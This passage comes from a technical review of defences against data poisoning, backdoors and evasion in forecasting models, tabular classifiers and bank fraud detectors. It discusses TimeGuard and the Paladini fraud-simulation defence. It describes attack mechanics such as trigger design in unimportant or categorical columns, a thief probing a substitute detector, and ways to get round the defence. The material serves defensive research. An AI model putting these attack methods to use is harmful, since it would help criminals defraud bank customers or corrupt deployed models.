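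A firm that takes over a poisoned model and keeps training it on its own clean data might gradually erase the backdoor. BackTime poisons the stored history, so the poison would return each time the firm retrained on that history.

### TimeGuard

Nguyen and colleagues developed TimeGuard to train a forecasting model on poisoned data without any vetted clean data. It judges each series separately, so a window can be excluded for one share and still be used for another. Training has four stages:

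1. A second network learns to run time backwards, reconstructing each window's history from its future. A backdoor teaches the model what should follow the trigger, but doesn't create an equally reliable link in the other direction. TimeGuard selects the 20% of windows that this network reconstructs best.
2. TimeGuard compares each window with its nearest neighbours and selects the 20% that resemble them least. Poisoned windows tend to look alike, since they share a target pattern and have similar triggers.
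3. The forecasting model trains for 10 passes on the windows that meet both conditions.
4. Over another 90 passes, TimeGuard expands the selection from 20% to 50% of the windows. At each update it shortlists the most distinctive windows, then chooses the ones that the model already forecasts best.

Nguyen and colleagues justify the comparison with neighbours by analysing kernel regression, a simple method that averages past outcomes and gives more weight to those with similar histories. For a history $x$ that contains the trigger, they prove that

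$$\|\hat{y}(x)-T(x)\|\;\le\;\frac{N_b\,M\,\kappa}{N_p\,e^{-\gamma\sigma^2}}+K\sigma.$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's forecast and $T(x)$ is the one the attacker wants. $N_p$ is the number of poisoned windows and $N_b$ the number of other windows. $\sigma$ measures how far the poisoned histories are from $x$, and $\kappa$ is the greatest similarity between $x$ and any history that isn't poisoned. $M$ limits how much the other outcomes differ from $T(x)$, $K$ limits how quickly the attacker's target changes with the history, and $\gamma$ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. This bound on the gap between the two forecasts falls as the poisoned windows get closer to $x$. It can still be high if clean windows far outnumber the poisoned ones or closely resemble $x$.

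The bound helps explain why tightly clustered poison works, but it doesn't rule out scattered poison, which the experiments suggest can also work. Nguyen and colleagues made an adaptive version of BackTime that penalised similarity between poisoned windows. Without a defence, forecasts were 15.3 from the attacker's pattern, compared with 14.2 for the original attack. TimeGuard still raised the distance to 30.6, less than the 39.3 it reached against the original.

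They also adapted 13 defences from other fields. The table shows some results for the original BackTime attack on the traffic data. A good defence keeps the clean error low and the distance from the attacker's pattern high.

| Defence | How it works | Clean data needed? | Clean error | Distance from attacker's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Spectral signatures | Removes outliers before training | No | 18.7 | 15.2 |
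| ABL | Uses early losses to isolate suspect windows | No | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| IMS | Searches for the trigger, then prunes the model | Yes | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| Fine-pruning | Prunes the model, then retrains it on clean data | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| PDB | Plants the defender's own backdoor to counteract the attacker's | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | Trains on selected windows of each series | No | 18.0 | 39.3 |

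ABL had little signal for telling poisoned windows from clean ones, because their losses became similar within a few training passes. Filters that classified whole windows also failed, because most series in each poisoned window were clean. TimeGuard failed in the same way when Nguyen and colleagues made it accept or reject whole windows.

The results depend on the dataset. On electricity transformer readings, TimeGuard achieved a distance of 1.44 from BackTime's pattern, hardly better than PDB's 1.42, and raised the clean error by 14%, so the abstract's claim that clean performance stays within 5% doesn't hold for every dataset. On the traffic data, training took 1.58 times as long as usual.

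A forecast can also be far from the attacker's pattern and still be wrong. On the traffic data, the distance under TimeGuard was 39.3 for BackTime's triggers but 104.7 for a fixed random trigger. If the defended models had ignored both triggers, the distances would probably have been more alike. The random trigger may have pushed the forecasts in a direction the attacker hadn't chosen. A trading firm could lose money on such a forecast even though the backdoor had failed.

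None of the 13 defences is a form of adversarial training, so the results don't show whether it protects forecasting models from backdoors. IMS is the most similar, because it also searches for a harmful change to the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues think it failed because it searched across all the series at once and so reconstructed only a blurred version of a trigger that affected some of them. Adversarial training that perturbs all the series together might have the same problem. A defender could instead perturb a few randomly chosen series at a time.

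The three main datasets cover traffic, weather and electricity, not finance. TimeGuard might be harder to use on returns, which are difficult to predict in either direction, so the reconstruction test could have little signal to use. The model also trains on at most half of each series at a time, which could hurt its forecasts when the useful signal is weak.

### An evasion test described as poisoning

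Ilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Boundaries*, compared defences with adversarial training in forecasts of mobile-network traffic. They describe the attacks as poisoning, but in this report's terms they are evasion, because the attacker alters the recent history that the model reads during testing and leaves the true future value unchanged.

The adversarially trained model learned from both normal histories and histories altered by PGD. The alternative combined a classifier that detected altered histories, a second network that cleaned them, and an ordinary forecasting model. In the best case, this system's mean squared error was 2.71 times lower than that of the adversarially trained models on normal data and 2.51 times lower on altered data. The attacks could change each value by up to 40% of the full range of the training data, far more than an attacker could change a share price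 without attracting attention.

This is useful evidence that a separate cleaning step can defend against evasion better than adversarial training does. It doesn't show what would happen if the training data already contained false histories and targets.

### Backdoors in tables

Researchers have studied far fewer backdoors in tabular data than in images. *CatBack* (2025) describes an early attack on jointly trained models. The attacker found the six least important columns and set each to a value above its maximum in the dataset. Unimportant columns suit an attacker because they otherwise have little effect on the model's predictions, and the trigger rarely conflicts with real information.

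A later and broader study, *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), introduced an attack called Tabdoor. *CatBack* reports significantly better results than Tabdoor, especially on more complex datasets. The CatBack attack exploits how models encode categorical data, which is common in loan applications and payment records.

Suppose a lender scales every column from 0 to 1, and an intruder adds loan records in which one column is set to 1.5, all labelled "repaid". A range check would find them. Without one, standard adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 would offer little protection. It would shift the poisoned values only to between 1.4 and 1.6, and genuine values to no more than 1.1, so the trigger would remain easy to distinguish in every training example.

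The same is true of decision trees. A single test, such as "is this value above 1.2?", separates every poisoned record from every genuine one. Under a robust split rule that allowed changes of 0.1, this test would look completely reliable, whereas tests on genuine features would look less so. Robust training might therefore make the tree more likely to use the trigger, much as Weng and colleagues found for stickers on images.

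A trigger made of valid values would pass the range check. If it depended on exact amounts, small perturbations during training might weaken it. But if it combined a rare loan purpose with a particular type of employer, a perturbation budget of 0.1 per column would never change either category, as in the FraudBench tests. The defender would have to switch categories during training.

The attacker also has to reproduce the trigger in a later application. That is easy if the trigger uses the loan purpose and the lender accepts whatever applicants state, but much harder if it uses fields from a credit bureau. To simulate this attack, a lender would therefore need one mask for the columns that an intruder can alter in the training data and another for those that an applicant can control. A backdoor trigger can use only columns in both masks.

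## A bank-fraud simulation that tests adversarial training against poisoning

Paladini and colleagues tested adversarial training against poisoned data in bank transfers, which none of the forecasting experiments did. They simulated a thief who keeps stealing from the same customers while the bank retrains its fraud detector on the thefts it missed. They repeated the attack on detectors trained with their own version of adversarial training. For most detectors, this defence sharply reduced the amount stolen, mainly by catching early frauds. The results give little reason to think that it protects a detector already trained on poisoned data.

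### The bank, the detectors and the thief

The dataset contains 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers of an Italian bank between October 2014 and February 2015. The legitimate transfers are real, and experts checked them by hand. About 1% of the transfers are frauds, and at least 87% of those are synthetic because the researchers had few real ones. Synthetic frauds may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the simulated losses are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how much a real thief could steal.

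The team attacked six detectors. Five use a single model: logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost, a small neural network or a linear support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates frauds from legitimate transfers using the boundary with the widest gap between them. The sixth detector, which the paper calls active learning, combines the random forest with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce typical records and so reproduces unusual ones poorly. The engineered features include the number of transfers to the same recipient in the past 24 hours and the time since the customer last used the same internet address.

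The researchers tuned the detectors to miss as few frauds as possible. All six caught more than 90% of ordinary frauds, but between 79% and 88% of their alarms were false.

Each simulation covers two months and 30 randomly chosen victims. The bank retrains its detector every week or every two weeks and gives recent transfers more weight, so a six-month-old transfer counts 37% as much as a new one. The thief can be greedy, conservative or something in between. A greedy thief may raise the amount by up to €5,000 at a time, and a conservative one by up to €2,500. The researchers ran every combination three times and averaged the results. Their main tables cover retraining every two weeks, as do the figures below unless stated otherwise.

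They tested three levels of knowledge:

- The black-box thief has seen some of the victims' past transfers but doesn't know the detector's features, algorithm, training data or retraining schedule.
- The grey-box thief also knows the features and the schedule.
- The white-box thief knows everything, including the defence, and can test frauds on an exact copy of the detector.

The black-box and grey-box thieves instead test their frauds on a substitute, an XGBoost model trained on the same bank's transfers from 2012 and 2013. Paladini and colleagues list the use of one bank's data for both attack and defence as a limitation.

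### How a fraud becomes poison

The attack uses the retraining loop described earlier. After each update, the thief returns with larger or more frequent transfers.

Before sending a transfer, the thief tests it on the substitute. If the substitute flags it, the thief lowers the amount and tries again, giving up when the amount is no longer worth stealing. The substitute rejected about nine in ten planned transfers. If the bank's detector flags a transfer that the substitute accepted, the bank freezes the account and the thief can no longer steal from that victim.

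Without a defence, the black-box thief stole between €41,995 and €349,876 on average, depending on the detector and the strategy. In one set of white-box tests, the average was €1,029,231. The detectors eventually caught a fraud against most victims of the black-box and grey-box thieves, but often after the thief had stolen money.

Every poisoned record must first succeed as an evasion, so a detector that is hard to evade takes in little poison.

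Freezing accounts strengthens this effect. If each fraud has the same chance $p$ of passing, and the first flagged fraud ends the thefts from that account, the thief can expect to get

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

frauds accepted per victim. With a 75% chance this is 3, and with a 20% chance it is 0.25. Cutting the chance of passing to about a quarter of its former level thus cuts the amount of poison to a twelfth.

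None of this helps against an intruder who edits stored records or an employee who changes labels.

### A €3,100 transfer and the four-step defence

Each time the bank retrains, the defence adds artificial frauds to the training data:

1. *Pre-training.* The bank trains the detector in the usual way, including any artificial frauds from earlier updates.
2. *Crafting.* It randomly selects real transfers made since the last update, turns them into frauds and recalculates their engineered features. It keeps only those that the pre-trained detector accepts as legitimate.
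3. *Augmentation.* It replaces the original transfers with these artificial frauds and labels them as fraud.
4. *Final training.* It trains the detector again on the altered dataset.

The paper illustrates the second step with a transfer of €3,100.

| Field | Customer's transfer | Artificial fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €3,100 | €3,100 |
| Time | 24 October 2014, 18:03:31 | 24 October 2014, 18:03:31 |
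| Recipient's account | Italian | A different account, in Spain |
| Internet connection | Italian network | Another Italian network, with a new address and session |
| SMS confirmation | Yes | No |
| Label | Legitimate | Fraud |

The amount and the time still fit the customer's habits. A thief can copy both, but has to send the money to an account they control and usually connects from a different device. The defender therefore changes only the fields that the thief can't make look normal, which avoids guessing how the thief will choose amounts and times. Melo and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with known frauds and making them look more legitimate.

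Here the label has to change from "legitimate" to "fraudulent", because a transfer to a thief's account is fraud however ordinary it looks. Standard adversarial training would have kept the original label.

At later updates, some of the artificial frauds target customers whose transfers the defender has altered before. Each altered field then has an equal chance of getting a new random value or repeating the value from the customer's previous artificial fraud. This imitates a thief who sometimes reuses a recipient or a connection. When the defender recalculates the engineered features, it temporarily treats the earlier artificial frauds as legitimate, as a bank that had missed them would.

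The detector thus trains on second thefts from accounts whose histories include a first theft. But the artificial frauds it trains on are always correctly labelled, so the defence doesn't simulate how false labels affect the model. Poison-simulating training for images comes closer to simulating how poison affects training.

Paladini and colleagues assume that the bank's dataset contains no undetected frauds of this kind before the attack starts. They consider this realistic because a bank can have experts inspect its records, as happened with their own data. The bank couldn't assume this about transfers that arrive during the attack. The defence doesn't check those transfers for poisoning, so an accepted fraud usually stays in the training data with its false label.

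They also assume that the bank knows how such attacks work in general, but not which strategy or substitute the thief is using. But the researchers chose how many artificial frauds to add by testing each detector on frauds from their own white-box attacks, a sample of the attacker's work that a real bank would not have. They gave the earliest frauds the most weight, which favoured settings that catch a thief early. The chosen share ranged from 10% for XGBoost to 50% for the SVM.

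### Effect on the thief's takings

The table shows the average amount stolen in each simulation, in thousands of euros, across the three strategies.

| Detector | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, defence | Grey-box, no defence | Grey-box, defence | White-box, no defence | White-box, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 53 | 49 | 57 | 25 | 274 | 207 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 316 | 87 | 673 | 295 |
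| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 276 | 97 | 502 | 326 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 81 | 14 | 294 | 89 |
| SVM | 291 | 25 | 251 | 36 | 920 | 247 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 158 | 0 | 424 | 102 |

In the black-box tests, losses fell by 99% for XGBoost, 57% for the neural network and only 6% for active learning. Against XGBoost, the grey-box thief stole nothing in any simulation.

Active learning was the exception. Its losses rose by 32% with the defence, from €46,622 to €61,491, when the black-box thief was conservative. The paper doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that the autoencoder learns without labels, so marking the artificial frauds as fraud may not help it.

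In the white-box tests, the reduction ranged from 18% for the neural network to 84% for the SVM, depending on the strategy. The bank flagged no frauds in these tests because the thief has an exact copy of the detector and sends only transfers that the copy accepts. The defence still limited how much money the thief got through.

### Standard adversarial training and anomaly detection

Paladini and colleagues also tried standard adversarial training, using FGSM, on the neural network. Average losses rose by 13% in the black-box tests and fell by 4% in the grey-box tests and 6% in the white-box tests. Their own defence cut the network's losses by 57%, 65% and 35% respectively.

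This is probably because FGSM makes small changes to the engineered features, while a thief's transfer to a new recipient can make large changes to many of them at once. A later thesis from the same university, *AdvBench* (Biarese, 2023), suggests that training against FGSM also prepares a detector for an attack that thieves would have little reason to use. It compared attack algorithms on five fraud detectors that the simulated bank retrained every two weeks. Gradient-based attacks, including FGSM, stole far less than attacks that used only the substitute's output, except when the attacker knew everything about the detector.

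The other comparison was with anomaly detection, which Paudice and Muñoz-González (2018) proposed as a defence against poisoning in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. This method uses a small set of trusted records to learn what normal data look like, then removes unusual records before training. They point out that an alternative, measuring how each record affects the model's performance, requires retraining once for every record, which would mean 475,767 times for this bank.

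Paladini and colleagues tested two versions of anomaly detection on all six detectors and found no consistent benefit, which fits their point that these frauds aren't outliers.

The results also show how much chance affects these simulations. With the same filter, the random forest's average losses rose by 46% in the black-box tests and fell by 32% in the grey-box tests. Paladini and colleagues attribute such swings to the random choice of victims. If they are right, the small changes under standard adversarial training and the 6% fall for active learning can't be distinguished from no effect. The same may be true of the neural network's 35% fall in the white-box tests, since the two anomaly filters raised that network's white-box losses by 38% and 39%. The falls of more than 70% for logistic regression, the random forest, the SVM and XGBoost in the black-box and grey-box tests are too large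 and consistent to be explained by chance.

### Blocked entry or resistance to poison

A defence could reduce losses by keeping poisoned data out of the training set or by making the detector less sensitive to any that gets in. Readers can estimate how much each contributed from the published tables.

The defence reduced the amount of poison accepted. For the SVM in the black-box tests, the share of submitted frauds accepted fell from 75% to 19%, and the number accepted fell from about 93 to 8 per simulation. For all six detectors, the number fell by a larger factor than the share, as expected from the argument about frozen accounts.

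If the defence also made detectors less sensitive to poison, the thief should have taken less from the victims whom the bank failed to protect. To check this, the next table shows the loss per victim in the black-box attacks, which is the total amount stolen divided by the number of victims whose accounts the bank never froze. This figure is calculated here and isn't in the paper. Each detector had 270 victims across the three strategies and three runs.

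| Detector | Victims never protected, no defence | Victims never protected, defence | Loss per unprotected victim, no defence | Loss per unprotected victim, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 40 | 34 | €11,900 | €13,100 |
| Logistic regression | 101 | 27 | €22,900 | €21,000 |
| Neural network | 111 | 50 | €21,600 | €20,500 |
| Random forest | 30 | 4 | €16,400 | €8,600 |
| SVM | 104 | 7 | €25,200 | €32,100 |
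| XGBoost | 77 | 4 | €21,800 | €3,000 |

For logistic regression and the neural network, the number of unprotected victims fell by more than half, but the thief took almost as much from each one as before. The loss per victim rose for the SVM. It fell for the random forest and XGBoost, but only four victims remained for each, too few to support a conclusion. The calculation is rough because the totals include money stolen from victims before the bank froze their accounts. Even so, most of the benefit seems to come from blocking the thief's entry.

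The white-box tests support the same conclusion. With XGBoost, the defence cut the number of accepted frauds from about 176 to 43 per simulation, but the average fraud was worth about €2,400 with or without it. For five of the six detectors, the thief's weekly takings grew faster with the defence. For active learning, the defence raised average growth from 47% to 83% a week.

The largest increase came when a greedy grey-box thief attacked the SVM. Weekly growth rose from 83% to 256%, although the total stolen fell by 68%. Only about one victim per simulation escaped protection in this test, so a few large thefts could have produced the increase. The paper's text pairs the increase with a 91% fall in losses, but that figure comes from the black-box test.

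Paladini and colleagues conclude that their defence works better against the first evasion than against later frauds. They think that once a fraud gets through, the detector is already poisoned and adapts to the thief's behaviour.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this growth comes from poisoning. The thief increases the thefts after every success, so takings would grow even if the detector stayed the same. Accepted frauds also change the victim's engineered features, with or without retraining. To isolate the effect of poisoning, the researchers would have to repeat the attack with a detector that the bank never retrains, or retrains only on correctly labelled transfers. None of their four experiments includes this comparison.

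Comparing retraining schedules partly tests whether poison in the training data drove the thefts, since more frequent retraining might then help the thief. In most cases, retraining weekly or every two weeks gave similar results. The main exception was the neural network in the white-box tests, where weekly retraining nearly doubled the losses, to between €728,843 and €913,697. Poisoning may not explain this increase, because the thief starts a new round after each update and so has about twice as many chances to increase the thefts with weekly retraining.

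This uncertainty matters because researchers dispute whether fraudsters can poison a real detector at all. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that fraudsters could get enough transactions accepted to affect training. In the undefended black-box tests, the bank accepted between 55 and 113 frauds per simulation on average, or 0.01% to 0.02% of its transfers. That was enough to steal large sums, but the simulation doesn't prove that so few records changed the detector's behaviour. If they didn't, the defence worked almost entirely by protecting against evasion.

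### The cost in false alarms

The defence increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. The last two months of the dataset contain about 170,000 transfers, so a detector that wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones would raise about 8,400 false alarms. A 13% increase would add about 1,100, and an 83% increase about 7,000. If each false alarm took €10 of staff time, the larger increase would cost the bank about €70,000 every two months, even if no one attacked it.

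The defence is likely to cause some extra false alarms because the detector learns that a transfer can be fraudulent even when the amount and time are typical, if the recipient and the connection are unfamiliar. An honest customer's payment to a holiday landlord from a hotel's network has much the same features.

When the researchers chose the defence's settings, they allowed it up to twice as many false positives. Adding more artificial frauds generally lowered performance on ordinary transfers, mostly because it led to more false positives. The neural network did worst, and its performance dropped steeply once artificial frauds exceeded 20%. Most detectors still caught ordinary frauds about as well as before, but the SVM and active learning got worse at it when the share of artificial frauds was high.

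### Attacks that the defence has not faced

The simulated thief steals a customer's login details and connects from another device. Malware can instead redirect a transfer that the customer is making, so the internet address and session are the customer's own. The bank's ordinary training data include synthetic frauds of this second type, but the artificial frauds that the defence adds don't imitate them. The defence may help less against redirected transfers because they lack the unfamiliar connection that the added frauds train the detector to recognise.

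The thief also sends about half of the fraudulent transfers abroad, which makes those transfers easier to spot. Ventura (2022), in *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, measured the difference with a stronger attack on 15 victims at a time. A conservative white-box attacker stole from about €975,000 to more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy, but only about €70,000 to €175,000 through transfers abroad.

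Ventura's attacker controls more of each transfer's features and tests frauds on several models combined. In the grey-box tests, the detectors caught between 0% and 50% of these attacks, compared with more than 58% for an earlier attack by Monti, one of Paladini's co-authors. *Improving poisoning attacks against banking fraud detection systems* (Romeo, 2022) reports another attack that stole up to 84 times as much as the existing method, though detectors were more likely to catch it. The multiple may be that large because the existing method stole very little in that case. Ventura and Biarese tested their attacks only on undefended detectors, so their results don't show how well the four-step defence would withstand them.

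The white-box tests only partly substitute for an adaptive attack. The thief can test each transfer on a copy of the defended detector, but still follows the original method of lowering the amount until the transfer passes. An adaptive thief would look for weaknesses in the defence itself, for example by sending the new recipient a few euros first, so that a later transfer of €3,100 goes to an account the customer appears to have paid before. The defence might catch this because some of its artificial frauds reuse an earlier recipient, but those frauds don't imitate a deliberate series of small payments.

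Paladini and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and provable guarantees for the defence to future work. They also suggest making the artificial follow-up frauds more like a real thief's, for instance by increasing the amounts over time. That would address the weakness in the later rounds more directly than adding more first-time frauds.

Each of the six detectors uses one model for the whole bank. Some banks may instead train a separate model for each customer, in which case a handful of accepted frauds would make up a much larger share of the model's training data. Poisoning could be more effective against such a model, and a defence that mainly blocks the first fraud would leave it more exposed if that fraud got through.

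No one appears to have published a test of the defence against an adaptive attack, or an independent replication. Ventura, Romeo and Biarese all wrote their theses at the Politecnico di Milano, where Paladini and colleagues developed the defence.
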